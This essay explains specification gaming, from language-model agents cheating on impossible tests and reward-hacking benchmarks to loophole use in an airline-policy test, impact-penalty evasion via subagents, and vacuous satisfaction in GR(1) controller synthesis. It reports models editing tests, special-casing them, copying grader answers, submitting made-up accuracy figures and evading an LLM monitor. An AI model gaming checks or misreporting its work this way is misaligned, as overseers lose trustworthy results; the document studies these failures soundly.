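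GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles, but it had no tools for these, which left it fewer ways to cheat. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that recognised a test and treated it as a special case, or that interfered with how the test compared values. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

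More capable models generally cheated more, but not in every family. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The rates, which are for 2025 models, show how much cheating depends on the instructions and the options available to a model. They are weak evidence of how often a model cheats on a task it could do properly.

| Change, on conflicting tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
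|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, puzzles | o3 | above 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instruction asked for a program that followed the description and passed all the tests, which was impossible. A second version left out the request to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time on the conflicting puzzles, so that request was not the only cause. The models also can't have taken the tests for a correction to the description, because the tests required two different answers to the same question, which no sensible program would give. The strictest version told the model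 to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to shape its code to pass them. This nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the puzzles but made only a modest difference on SWE-bench.

Restricting access to the tests worked more reliably. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models did somewhat worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not edit them preserved that performance. This reduced cheating most in models that relied on editing the tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1, but did not stop the other methods of cheating.

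Using a second language model to detect cheating was less successful. These monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 kept a behaviour that its task was to remove, citing compatibility with older versions, and the monitor accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

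### Shortcuts when an honest solution exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often models take shortcuts on tasks they could do properly. The tasks resembled ordinary data processing, with several steps each and a few opportunities to cheat that fit naturally into the work, such as a checking program the model could read. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

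In one task, the model had to search a large log file and list the entries that met certain conditions. Doing this properly took about eight steps. In one run, o3 came across a grader's file that already contained the list and copied it, which took only two steps. The list was correct, so o3 had met the goal and delivered the result the user supposedly wanted, but without doing the search. The task's designer had assumed that the answer could only be found in the log. When Thaman removed the grader's file, o3 did the search properly.

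Another task asked for a trained prediction model and a report of its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, worked out that the program never opened the prediction model, and submitted made-up accuracy figures with an empty file. The goal called for a working model, so the failure was in the checker. A separate check on hidden data exposed the exploit. In 72% of the runs with exploits, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale. In this run, the rationale was that time was short and a valid submission mattered most.

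Thaman then made the tasks harder to exploit, for example by removing access to files that the model did not need. This reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models' success rate did not fall. Closing particular loopholes stopped most of the exploits that used them, as it had with GenProg, but unlike GenProg these models could often do the task without the shortcut.

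Thaman found that models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Zhong and colleagues found the reverse in *ImpossibleBench*, with more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier. Both findings can be true. Making a task harder in Thaman's benchmark makes the honest solution more difficult to find, so a shortcut becomes more attractive. The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* have no honest solution at any difficulty, and a model may need to understand a complicated program before it can cheat.

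Cheating can also distort measurements of what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

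If attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, its time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a wide confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate then have no data. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It infers from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model is not far ahead of its rivals, which makes the highest figure hard to believe. The written goals and the model's behaviour were the same in all three calculations, which differed only in how they scored cheating. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate it detected depends partly on the test.

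In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in which many agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the apparent motive was mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### Whether training on rewards is to blame

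Developers typically train language-model agents with rewards before anyone gives them a goal in words. A defender of goals could therefore argue that the models learned to cheat from badly designed rewards and kept cheating when given goals.

Some evidence supports this. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, widespread cheating appeared only after reinforcement learning. Thaman's benchmark included V3 and R1-Zero, two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 exploited the benchmark's tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks.

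Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but acknowledges that the two models differ in everything after their initial training. R1-Zero was trained with rewards, but it also missed the examples of good conduct that V3 may have learned from. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluations, treats the comparison as only suggestive because it covers one family of models, and warns against pooling cheating rates from different benchmarks. Training with rewards also does not always lead to cheating on these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no exploits, although Thaman describes reinforcement learning as standard for models of this kind.

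The objection also has a weakness that better data would not fix. The reward in *Countdown-Code*, given for passing a test, was a yes-or-no goal predicate written as a number, so blaming the reward means blaming the goal. The models learned to cheat because cheating could satisfy that predicate.

Program repair can be done without a reward. GenProg does use one, since it scores candidates by the number of tests they pass, but the score gave it little guidance. Most of the defects had only one failing test, so the faulty program was already one test short of a perfect score, with no score in between. RSRepair dropped the score and searched at random, and it reportedly found patches faster than GenProg did. Of its 44 plausible patches, meaning those that passed all the tests, 40 were wrong.

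Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that tries a fixed list of simple edits, each of which removes some functionality, and accepts a patch if the program then gives the right output on every test input. It does not learn, evolve or score candidates. For each defect where it succeeded, the list contained 737 to 1,699 candidates. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, but correct patches for three. The team had already corrected the faulty test scripts, so the incorrect patches for the other 24 defects passed because of what the tests left out.

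Kali's patches are all deletions because it can't make any other kind of change. They show that the tests accept such patches and that finding them requires neither a reward nor a clever search. GenProg and RSRepair could make more complicated repairs, but most of their patches also amounted to deletions.

In the earlier example, nearly all of the 1,000 passing plans were fine, so only a system that optimised was at much risk of choosing a bad one. But for these repair tools, so few correct patches were available, and so many bad ones passed the tests, that even a random search usually returned a bad one. A yes-or-no goal can therefore go wrong with hardly any optimisation if the tests are weak enough.

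None of this explains why language models cheat. GenProg's only information about what the programmers wanted was the tests, so it had no instruction to disobey. GPT-5 had a plain-English description of the task and an order not to change the tests. It could evidently understand such instructions, since stricter ones cut its cheating on the puzzles from 92% to 1%. An agent that understands what its user wants but passes the tests some other way has a problem that a repair tool like GenProg could not have, and it may well come from the agent's training.

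The repair tools also cannot show how much rewards contribute to models reaching goals in unintended ways. That would require training copies of one model with and without rewards, keeping everything else the same, and then giving them the same goals in words. *Countdown-Code* comes closest to this comparison, and its results suggest that rewards play a large part. But its reward and its goal were the same test, so it cannot show whether a model trained on sounder rewards would still cheat when given a weak goal.

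## Constraints obeyed in unintended ways

A system that is forbidden to exploit one loophole in a goal may exploit another. Zhong and colleagues told their models not to edit the tests. Some models obeyed but still passed by writing code that recognised a test and treated it as a special case.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, explains why this should be expected in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. When designers penalise a system's highest-scoring plan, the system switches to the next-best one, as the optimiser did in the example of the 1,000 plans. Similar plans usually score well for the same reasons, so the next-best plan is often a close variant that the penalty doesn't cover.

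Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, applies the argument to constraints as well as penalties in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. He points out that the forbidden behaviour probably scored highly, since the system had chosen it.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI system that tries to make people happy. It starts with jokes and help around the house, but as it becomes more capable it begins planning to give people heroin. The programmers penalise this, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list, and it looks into inventing a new one. When they forbid it to drug anyone by force, it considers paying people to do the drugging, and later an advertising campaign to promote voluntary use. After each patch the system goes back to taking out the rubbish, and it seems to behave well until it is capable enough to think of something else. Good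 behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that a more capable version will behave well.

The argument depends on three conditions. The system must choose plans for their results, or search in some other way that leads from a blocked plan to a similar one. It must also act in a world too complicated for the designers to list all the similar plans. This condition fails in noughts and crosses, where a designer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight plays the same role. Finally, the system must lack a complete description of what the designers value. A chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches, because its programmers can define checkmate exactly.

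Yudkowsky concludes that designers should list the kinds of plan a system may use, rather than forbid some kinds and allow the rest. In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that it looks hopeless to maximise something and rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties, so he doubted that sensible people would build such systems. Yudkowsky thought that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a wide range of options anyway. People do build simple systems this way, and the usual method of training under a constraint is to maximise an objective while penalising violations.

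### Walking without feet

Lehman and colleagues collected a story about a six-legged robot. Antoine Cully and his team wanted it to keep walking after it lost the use of a leg or a motor, so they first ran a search in simulation for many different gaits. The search sorted gaits by the share of time that each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait for every combination of the six shares. Each combination was in effect a constraint on a search that maximised speed.

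The team assumed that one combination was impossible, the one in which all six feet touch the ground 0% of the time. The search found a gait for it anyway. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. (The measurement left out the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position didn't count against it.)

Lehman and colleagues class this gait as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. That seems right, because the gaits were meant to help a damaged robot walk, and a robot with six damaged feet could use this one. If the rule had been meant to stop the robot from scratching a floor, the same gait would have been gaming, because elbows scratch floors too.

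Another story in the collection is closer to gaming. A robot arm had to move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers tried to prevent grasping by disabling the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box about clumsily. The search found a way to strike the box that forced the fingers apart and wedged the box firmly between them, so the arm could still grasp the box and carry it almost anywhere.

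### Asking for "some" rings

An instruction in ordinary language can also act as a constraint. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told language models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as they could, but to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some". Giving nothing would break the rule, but a model could give one ring and obey it in a sense that the user almost certainly didn't intend.

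Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. It did so whether it had 10 objects or 10,000, and whether they were cheap or expensive. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most of the other models gave more than one. Llama and Gemini had not misunderstood the user, since both answered "more than one" every time Choi and colleagues asked whether the user wanted one object or more than one.

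A second experiment used rules that are ambiguous because they combine "and" and "or" without a comma. In one card game, a player earns 10 points if the card is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew a black, heart-shaped card with an H. The card earns 10 points if the rule means "(diamond and white) or H", but 90 if it means "diamond and (white or H)". Claude set out both readings in its written reasoning and claimed the 90 points.

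A model might do this because it always groups the words the same way, so Choi and colleagues paired each game with a version that reversed the payoffs. A model that never changed its grouping would average half of the possible gain across the two versions. Several of the larger models gained more, which means they changed their reading to suit the payoff, although none came close to doing so every time. A similar experiment with tax rules is harder to interpret because many models indicated that the government would prefer people to pay less.

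These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had instructions to keep the rings. Some of them could use an ambiguity when another instruction gave them a reason to, but the results don't show that a model would look for one without such an instruction.

### Changing a ticket that cannot be changed

Claude Opus 4.5 found loopholes without being told to favour one side, according to Anthropic's system card for the model (November 2025). This happened on *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for simulated customers. In the airline part of the test, the model must deny requests that violate a written policy.

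The policy does not allow changes to flights on a basic economy ticket. A separate clause lets all customers change cabin, and customers in the other cabins may change their flights. Claude Opus 4.5 combined these rules by upgrading the customer to a higher cabin and then changing the flights, with the option of downgrading the ticket afterwards. Another route it found was to cancel the booking and make a new one for the dates the customer wanted. It reasoned that this was not a "modification".

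The test's expected answer was a refusal, so it scored these answers as failures. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, defends the upgrade as an insightful and legitimate way to help a distressed customer. The policy permitted each step, and the customer paid the difference in fare, so the airline had in effect sold a more expensive, flexible ticket. A customer might be grateful to a human agent who knew the rules well enough to suggest this.

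The system card is less favourable, describing the behaviour as following the letter of instructions but not their spirit. The announcement also acknowledges that such a workaround could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The defence is strongest when the customer keeps the upgrade. If the customer can downgrade again and get the difference back, anyone who knows the trick can avoid the restriction on basic economy tickets.

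Whether this is gaming depends on what the airline wanted, which can't be checked because the airline is fictional. Cao (2026) argues in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* that the policy doesn't settle the matter. A human employee could ask a supervisor, but the agents in this test may transfer a customer to a person only if they can't handle the request themselves. Cao ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times each on all 50 airline tasks and found that seven tasks depended on gaps like this in the policy. Two of the seven concerned the upgrade route, and the models gave the expected answer in 1 of 12 runs on one and 6 of 12 on the other.

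The test's maintainers later revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. Under the same clause, one revised task allows the upgrade route and another requires the agent to refuse it. When Anthropic instead reworded the policy to make clear that the aim was to prevent *any* path to a modification, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the model did not have a fixed aim of getting round the rule.

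Software can also close such gaps, as the shop in the same test shows. Cao found two ambiguities in the shop's policy, but no agent could exploit either. Once an agent modifies an order, the order's status changes and the software rejects any further change. The airline's software leaves several rules for the agent to enforce, and a reservation keeps its status after a change, so an agent can combine permitted steps. The airline's policy is also more complicated, and Cao acknowledges that a comparison of two domains can't separate the effect of a complicated policy from that of weak enforcement.

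### Building a second robot

Some researchers have tried to write constraints that don't depend on a list of forbidden acts. An *impact penalty* lowers an agent's reward when it changes the world too much, in the hope of discouraging side effects that nobody thought of. One kind, *attainable utility preservation*, measures the change by how much easier or harder it has become for the agent to achieve some other goal.

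In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong shows how an agent could get round this kind of penalty. His agent moves on a grid and earns a reward when a robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how easily the agent could reach a *red* button. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, being n steps from the red button is worth 0.9ⁿ. If the agent starts 8 steps away and walks past the button at a distance of one step, this value rises from 0.43 to 0.90, and the agent is penalized for the increase of 0.47. If the penalty has a high weight, the agent has to take a longer corridor instead of the short one past the red button.

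But the grid also contains the parts of a second robot, which the agent can assemble and send down the short corridor while staying where it is. The second robot may pass right beside the red button, but the agent is still 8 steps away, so the value remains 0.43 and the penalty is zero.

The agent can also build the robot without incurring a penalty. Before attaching the robot's legs, the agent programs it to do nothing until it sees that the agent is not heading for the red button. The penalty is calculated as if the agent would head straight for the button, so the robot never does anything in that calculation.

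How much freedom this gives depends on the comparison the penalty uses. The version above compares against a world in which the agent did nothing from the start, which still imposes some limits. If the second robot steps on the red button, the penalty rises because the agent could have obtained that result by waiting. But the second robot only has to avoid pressing the button, whereas the original penalty restricted the agent's *power* to press it.

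Another version compares the result of each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on that step. Once the second robot exists, the agent can stay still forever. Staying still is the same as doing nothing, so the penalty is zero whatever the second robot does.

Armstrong also considers a patch for the second version, in which the calculation looks several steps ahead and assumes that the agent follows some fixed policy. The agent can respond by building a robot that preserves the agent's abilities only while the agent follows that policy, and otherwise acts freely. The patch limits this robot only if the fixed policy is to do nothing, because the robot then can't tell the imagined situation from the real one.

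The penalty could also cover the second robot's abilities, but that would require a precise definition of a second agent, which Armstrong doubts anyone can give. For example, the agent might roll a boulder towards the blue button, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could do if it wanted to reach the red one. The agent may not even need a helper. It can disable its own ability to turn, which makes the red button unreachable, and then walk straight past it.

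Armstrong devised these strategies himself, so they are not evidence that a learning system would find them. He also found that they work less well against a penalty for *losing* power, since an agent that gives its only legs to an independent robot can no longer reach the red button. But the examples show that a constraint can be general in form and still miss something important. This one was meant to limit effects on the world, but it measured only what one agent could do.

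### Dirt under the rug

In a very small world, a designer can write a constraint that covers every loophole. Osei's preprint *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does this for a cleaning robot. The robot has 40 steps on a 5 × 5 grid that contains four units of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover it with a rug.

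A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. Its count rises by 1 when the robot covers dirt, and also when the robot picks dirt up. The true reward is the number of units delivered to the bin. Osei adds a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and a further 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the end. Each unit of dirt can then contribute to the totals in only four ways:

| What happens to the unit | Sensor total | True total | Cost total |
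|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up but still carried at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left where it was | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the first number is the sum of the other two, so the same holds for a whole episode:

sensor total = true total + cost total.

The cost therefore equals the gap between the proxy and the true reward. If a designer could guarantee that the cost never exceeds K, the true total would be at least the sensor total minus K in every episode, not just on average.

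Osei trained one agent on the sensor's count alone. It covered two units of dirt and delivered none, so its totals were 2 = 0 + 2. A second agent, trained with the cost as well, covered nothing and delivered two units, for totals of 3 = 2 + 1. (The figures for the first agent don't quite agree. Osei also gives it a final sensor reading of 23, but the room starts at 20, so three cells must have stopped looking dirty. If the robot was still carrying a third unit, the totals would be 3 = 0 + 3, and the equation would still hold.)

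The improvement is clear, but it depended heavily on Osei designing the environment with both exploits in mind and writing a cost term for each. The cost equals the sensor total minus the true total, so anyone who can calculate it can also calculate the true reward. Osei correctly stresses that the agent never receives the true reward in training, but subtracting the cost from the sensor total gives exactly that reward. Rewarding deliveries would have been simpler in this environment. A cost like this would be more useful where cheating is easier to detect than success.

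The experiment also doesn't compare a constraint with a reward. Osei subtracted twice the cost from the training reward and kept that weight fixed, so the second agent was maximising an ordinary reward function, though one with more information than the first agent's. Roy and colleagues instead let the learner adjust the weights until it met its limits.

The fixed weight may also leave a small loophole. Covering dirt raises the sensor's count by 1 but carries a penalty of 2, so the robot never benefits from it. The penalty for undelivered dirt, however, applies only at the final step, and the discount factor is 0.95. Fourteen steps earlier, a penalty of 2 is worth 2 × 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.98, slightly less than the 1 the robot gains by picking the dirt up. If we ignore the small bonuses that guide the robot towards its next target, picking up dirt at least 14 steps before the end and never delivering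 it is better than leaving it alone.

The second agent ended the episode with one unit undelivered. Osei writes that it did not abandon any dirt, but an agent that covered nothing can have a cost of 1 only if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The discounting might have caused this, or just poor navigation. Osei reports that the robot tended to move back and forth near the edges of the grid.

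Demonstrations may explain much of the rest. Osei recorded 20 episodes of genuine cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch for the second agent. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the first agent. The penalty removes the incentive to cover, but it doesn't help the robot discover the long sequence of moves that ends at the bin. Osei reports no agent that had the demonstrations without the penalty, so their separate effects are unknown. The second agent also trained for longer, with 800 episodes compared with 500 for the first.

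Both agents trained on a single layout, with the dirt, the bin and the starting position always in the same places. Osei tested two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, one that covered dirt and one that delivered it. They earned nearly the same sensor reading (24.0 and 23.9), although the first delivered nothing and the second delivered 3.6 units on average. So the gap between the sensor reading and the amount delivered does not depend on the layout, but it is unknown whether the trained agent's good behaviour does.

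### Leaving out one term

Suppose Osei had overlooked the rug and charged the robot only for undelivered dirt. The equation would become

sensor total = true total + cost total + units covered.

The first agent's totals would then be 2 = 0 + 0 + 2. Its cost is zero, so it obeys even the strictest limit, although it delivers nothing. It could cover all four units and still obey the limit.

If Osei had instead charged only for covering, the second agent's totals would be 3 = 2 + 0 + 1. This omission matters less because the robot can carry only one unit at a time, so the missing term is at most 1. A constraint that leaves out one exploit can still be useful if the designers know how much an agent can gain from that exploit.

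New abilities can also make the equation false. If the robot could carry four units, it could pick up all the dirt and keep it. The sensor total would be 4 and the true total 0, but the cost would be only 1, since it depends on whether the robot is carrying dirt, not how much. Osei notes that the result depends on the one-unit limit and shouldn't be assumed to hold elsewhere. Yudkowsky's programmers have the same problem, because their penalties cover every plan the system can think of only until it becomes more capable.

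### Covering the whole gap

A constraint helps reliably when its cost is always at least as large as the gap between what the specification measures and what the designer wants. A limit of K on that cost then guarantees that the true total is no more than K below the proxy. The cost equals the gap in Osei's gridworld, but it can also be larger. This is a practical advantage, because a designer who can't describe the gap exactly may still be able to forbid a broader set of behaviors that includes every case where it occurs.

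Anthropic reworded the airline policy to forbid any path to a modification. That covers the upgrade, the cancellation and any other route a more capable model might find, whereas a rule against upgrading first would have covered only the upgrade. The shop's software goes further and rejects all later changes to an order. Yudkowsky's suggestion of allowing only approved kinds of plan is the most restrictive.

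Broader constraints also forbid some harmless behaviour. Under the reworded policy, an agent would presumably have to turn away a customer who is happy to pay for a better ticket and keep it. Broader constraints also make some tasks impossible. Cully's team could have ruled out elbow-walking by forbidding any part of the robot to touch the ground, but then the robot couldn't have walked at all.

A broad rule also needs a checker that can recognise everything the rule forbids. An airline can compare a customer's flights before and after a conversation, whatever steps the agent took. Yudkowsky's programmers have no similar check. They can list drugs as forbidden, but to rule out every bad way of making people happy, they would need a test for which ways are bad, and they were unable to write down that part of their intent.

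## Controllers built automatically from logical specifications

A formula in temporal logic has one exact meaning, unlike an airline's policy, which people can interpret differently. In *reactive synthesis*, an engineer writes a specification as such a formula, and a tool either constructs a controller that satisfies it however its environment behaves or reports that no such controller exists. The method uses no reward and no training. If specification gaming came only from rewards, learning or loose wording, it should not occur here.

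### If the assumptions hold, so do the guarantees

A robot can seldom promise to do its job whatever the world does. If it has to patrol two rooms and somebody keeps the door between them locked, no program will help. So the specification has two parts. The *assumptions*, A, describe how the environment behaves, where the environment means everything the program doesn't control. The *guarantees*, G, describe what the program must achieve. The tool then looks for a controller that satisfies

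A → G,

which reads "if the assumptions hold, then so do the guarantees".

The tool treats the specification as a never-ending game in which the environment and the controller take turns. The controller wins a play if the guarantee G holds or the assumption A about the environment fails. A specification is *realisable* if the controller has a strategy that wins against every possible behaviour of the environment. The tool checks this by computing over all the states of the game rather than a sample. A controller built this way comes with a proof that it satisfies its specification.

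Doing this for every formula of linear temporal logic takes time that is doubly exponential in the formula's length. Many tools therefore accept only a fragment called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". It allows conditions on the start, *safety* rules that must hold at every step, and *liveness* goals that must come true again and again. A liveness goal has the form G F p, "always eventually p". (The operator G, "always", is unrelated to the G that stands for the guarantees.)

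An "if A then B" requirement is met whenever A is false, so a system can satisfy it *vacuously* by making A false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a football coach who promises the owners a win as long as none of his players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring one of his own players shortly before the end of the game.

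### The robot in the maze

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. A robot and a moving obstacle share a maze with three columns and two rows:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Robot's goal | – | Obstacle's goal |
| Lower row | Obstacle's goal and start | – | Robot's goal and start |

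Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the middle column is the only way between the rows. In each round, the obstacle moves first and the robot responds. Each can stay or take one step into an empty cell.

The robot must visit both of its goals for ever:

G = G F (robot upper left) ∧ G F (robot lower right).

An obstacle that sat in a middle cell and never moved would make this impossible. The designers therefore assume that the obstacle is another robot with rounds of its own:

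A = G F (obstacle lower left) ∧ G F (obstacle upper right).

The obstacle's route and timing are unknown, but an obstacle that keeps visiting both corners must repeatedly leave the middle, which is enough to make the task possible.

The designers had roughly this strategy in mind:

1. The robot waits in the lower right until the obstacle has moved to the upper row.
2. It steps into the lower middle cell and waits for the obstacle to reach the upper right.
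3. It goes up through the middle and across to the upper left.
4. The two change places again in the same way, and the cycle repeats.

Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, and got a different strategy. If the obstacle sets out at once, the robot waits as before until the obstacle has gone up, then crosses to the lower left and stays there forever. The obstacle can never get back to its own goal in that corner, so A is false. If the obstacle doesn't set out at once, the robot steps into the lower middle cell and stays there. This traps the obstacle in its starting corner, so it can never reach the upper right and A is again false. The robot never visits the upper left in either case, and A → G is true in both.

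The fault was in the formula, which turned A into a condition that the robot could break, when the designers meant it as a description of how the obstacle would behave. The tool had no bug, and its proof was valid. The world was also simple enough to describe, since the robot and the obstacle can stand in only 30 different arrangements.

Both strategies win the game, and A → G does not rank one above the other. A larger example suggests how a tool may end up producing the bad one. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, had a robot patrol between two cells of a 15 × 8 grid that it shared with a moving obstacle. They assumed that the obstacle would eventually move away if the two stood next to each other for long enough. When the obstacle was in a corner, the synthesised robot went to block it in instead of heading for its goal, unless it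 was already very close to the goal. One would expect this of a method that takes whichever win is nearer, much like the system that always picked the shortest of 1,000 passing plans.

### Requirements met for the wrong reason

Hardware engineers knew about vacuous satisfaction long before this. In *verification*, a tool checks whether an existing design meets a specification such as "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A chip on which no request ever occurs passes this check, but the pass is a warning, since the engineers presumably expected requests to occur. Beer and colleagues, who first treated the problem formally in the 1990s, reported from experience that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first ran formal verification on a new design.

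In verification a vacuous pass is an accident, because nobody designs a chip to avoid requests, but a synthesis tool generates the controller's behaviour and can therefore cause one. Bloem and colleagues give an example in which the controller must grant every request. The environment must keep sending requests forever, but it may not repeat a request until the controller has granted the last one. If the controller never grants anything, the environment can send only one request. The environment has then failed to keep sending requests, so the controller satisfies its specification by doing nothing.

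GR(1) tools have a partial defence against this called *strict implication*, which requires the controller to obey its safety rules for at least as long as the environment obeys its own. If the guarantee is "grant each request in the next step", the idle controller loses because it breaks a rule at the first missed grant, before the environment has broken any. But if the guarantee is "grant each request *eventually*", the controller has not definitely broken it at any step, so the idle controller wins again. The robot's goals in the maze are of this second kind.

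### How often specifications allow it

A specification is *non-well-separated* if a controller can satisfy it by preventing the environment from meeting the assumptions, without meeting the guarantees. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) studies 79 specifications and concludes that the problem is common.

A tool can test whether a controller could win by forcing the environment to violate an assumption. The tool keeps the assumptions, drops the controller's safety rules and starting conditions, replaces its goals with one that nothing can achieve, and then solves the game as usual. Since the controller can't reach the impossible goal, it can win only by forcing a violation. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) also uses this method. In the maze, the designers would ask the robot to keep visiting a cell that doesn't exist. The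 robot can still win by parking in the lower left, so the specification fails the test.

The test can raise false alarms because it removes the controller's own safety rules, which might have forbidden the trick it reports. Also, a specification that permits a trick need not lead to a controller that uses it, just as a hackable reward need not be hacked. The result for the 79 specifications therefore shows how often such tricks are possible, but not how often tools build controllers that use them.

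Majumdar and colleagues say that slugs and similar tools regularly produce controllers that satisfy a specification by keeping the environment from meeting an assumption. This has also happened on a physical robot. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016), the forklift was supposed to keep picking up cargo at one station and delivering it to another. One controller instead made it stop at a station forever, which prevented the environment from meeting an assumption. Under the specification, the station sensor's reading could not change while the forklift stood still, so the sensor would keep detecting a station for as long as the forklift stayed there.

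This would have been hard to discover by reading the controllers, because those for the two final versions of the forklift had 3,412 and 2,888 states. They were built from specifications with 19 and 23 assumptions and guarantees.

Beginners also run into the problem. Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed 20 students through a semester of building controllers for patrolling robots, a vacuum cleaner and a traffic junction. The students wrote 88 specifications and saved 599 versions of them. The paper lists non-well-separation among the inherent problems that keep synthesis from fulfilling its promise, along with specifications that no controller can satisfy and long running times. Ma'ayan and Maoz deliberately did not teach the students how synthesis works, which may have made the problem harder to spot, but software engineers new to the method would be in the same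 position.

These specifications can also be vacuous in a more harmless way. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that GR(1) specifications often contain vacuous elements, and that removing them sometimes makes synthesis much faster. Such redundancy isn't gaming, but it may mean that whoever wrote the specification misjudged what it requires.

### Repairing the specification by hand

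Engineers who know about the fault can try to remove it from the specification. *Spectra* (2019), a specification language with its own tools, helps them do this. The tools show a strategy that forces the environment to violate the assumptions made about it, and they highlight a minimal set of assumptions responsible.

Ehlers and colleagues illustrate the limits of this approach with the example of a door. The specification assumes that the door will be open again and again, but also that it never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. If the robot stands there for ever, the door stays shut, which breaks the first assumption, and the robot no longer has to carry out its mission. The designers could remove this loophole by allowing the door to stay closed while the robot is there, but that would block only one strategy. Ehlers and colleagues object that such cases can be numerous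 and hard to find, and that having to list them would defeat the purpose of synthesis.

Another way to exclude the trick is to write only assumptions that the environment can meet whatever the controller does. Bloem and colleagues describe this as an existing guideline called *assumption compatibility*. A tool can check it by swapping the two players' roles. However, Bloem and colleagues consider the guideline rather strong. In the maze, for example, the obstacle cannot visit both of its corners if the robot tries to stop it, so the guideline would reject the specification even though a good strategy exists.

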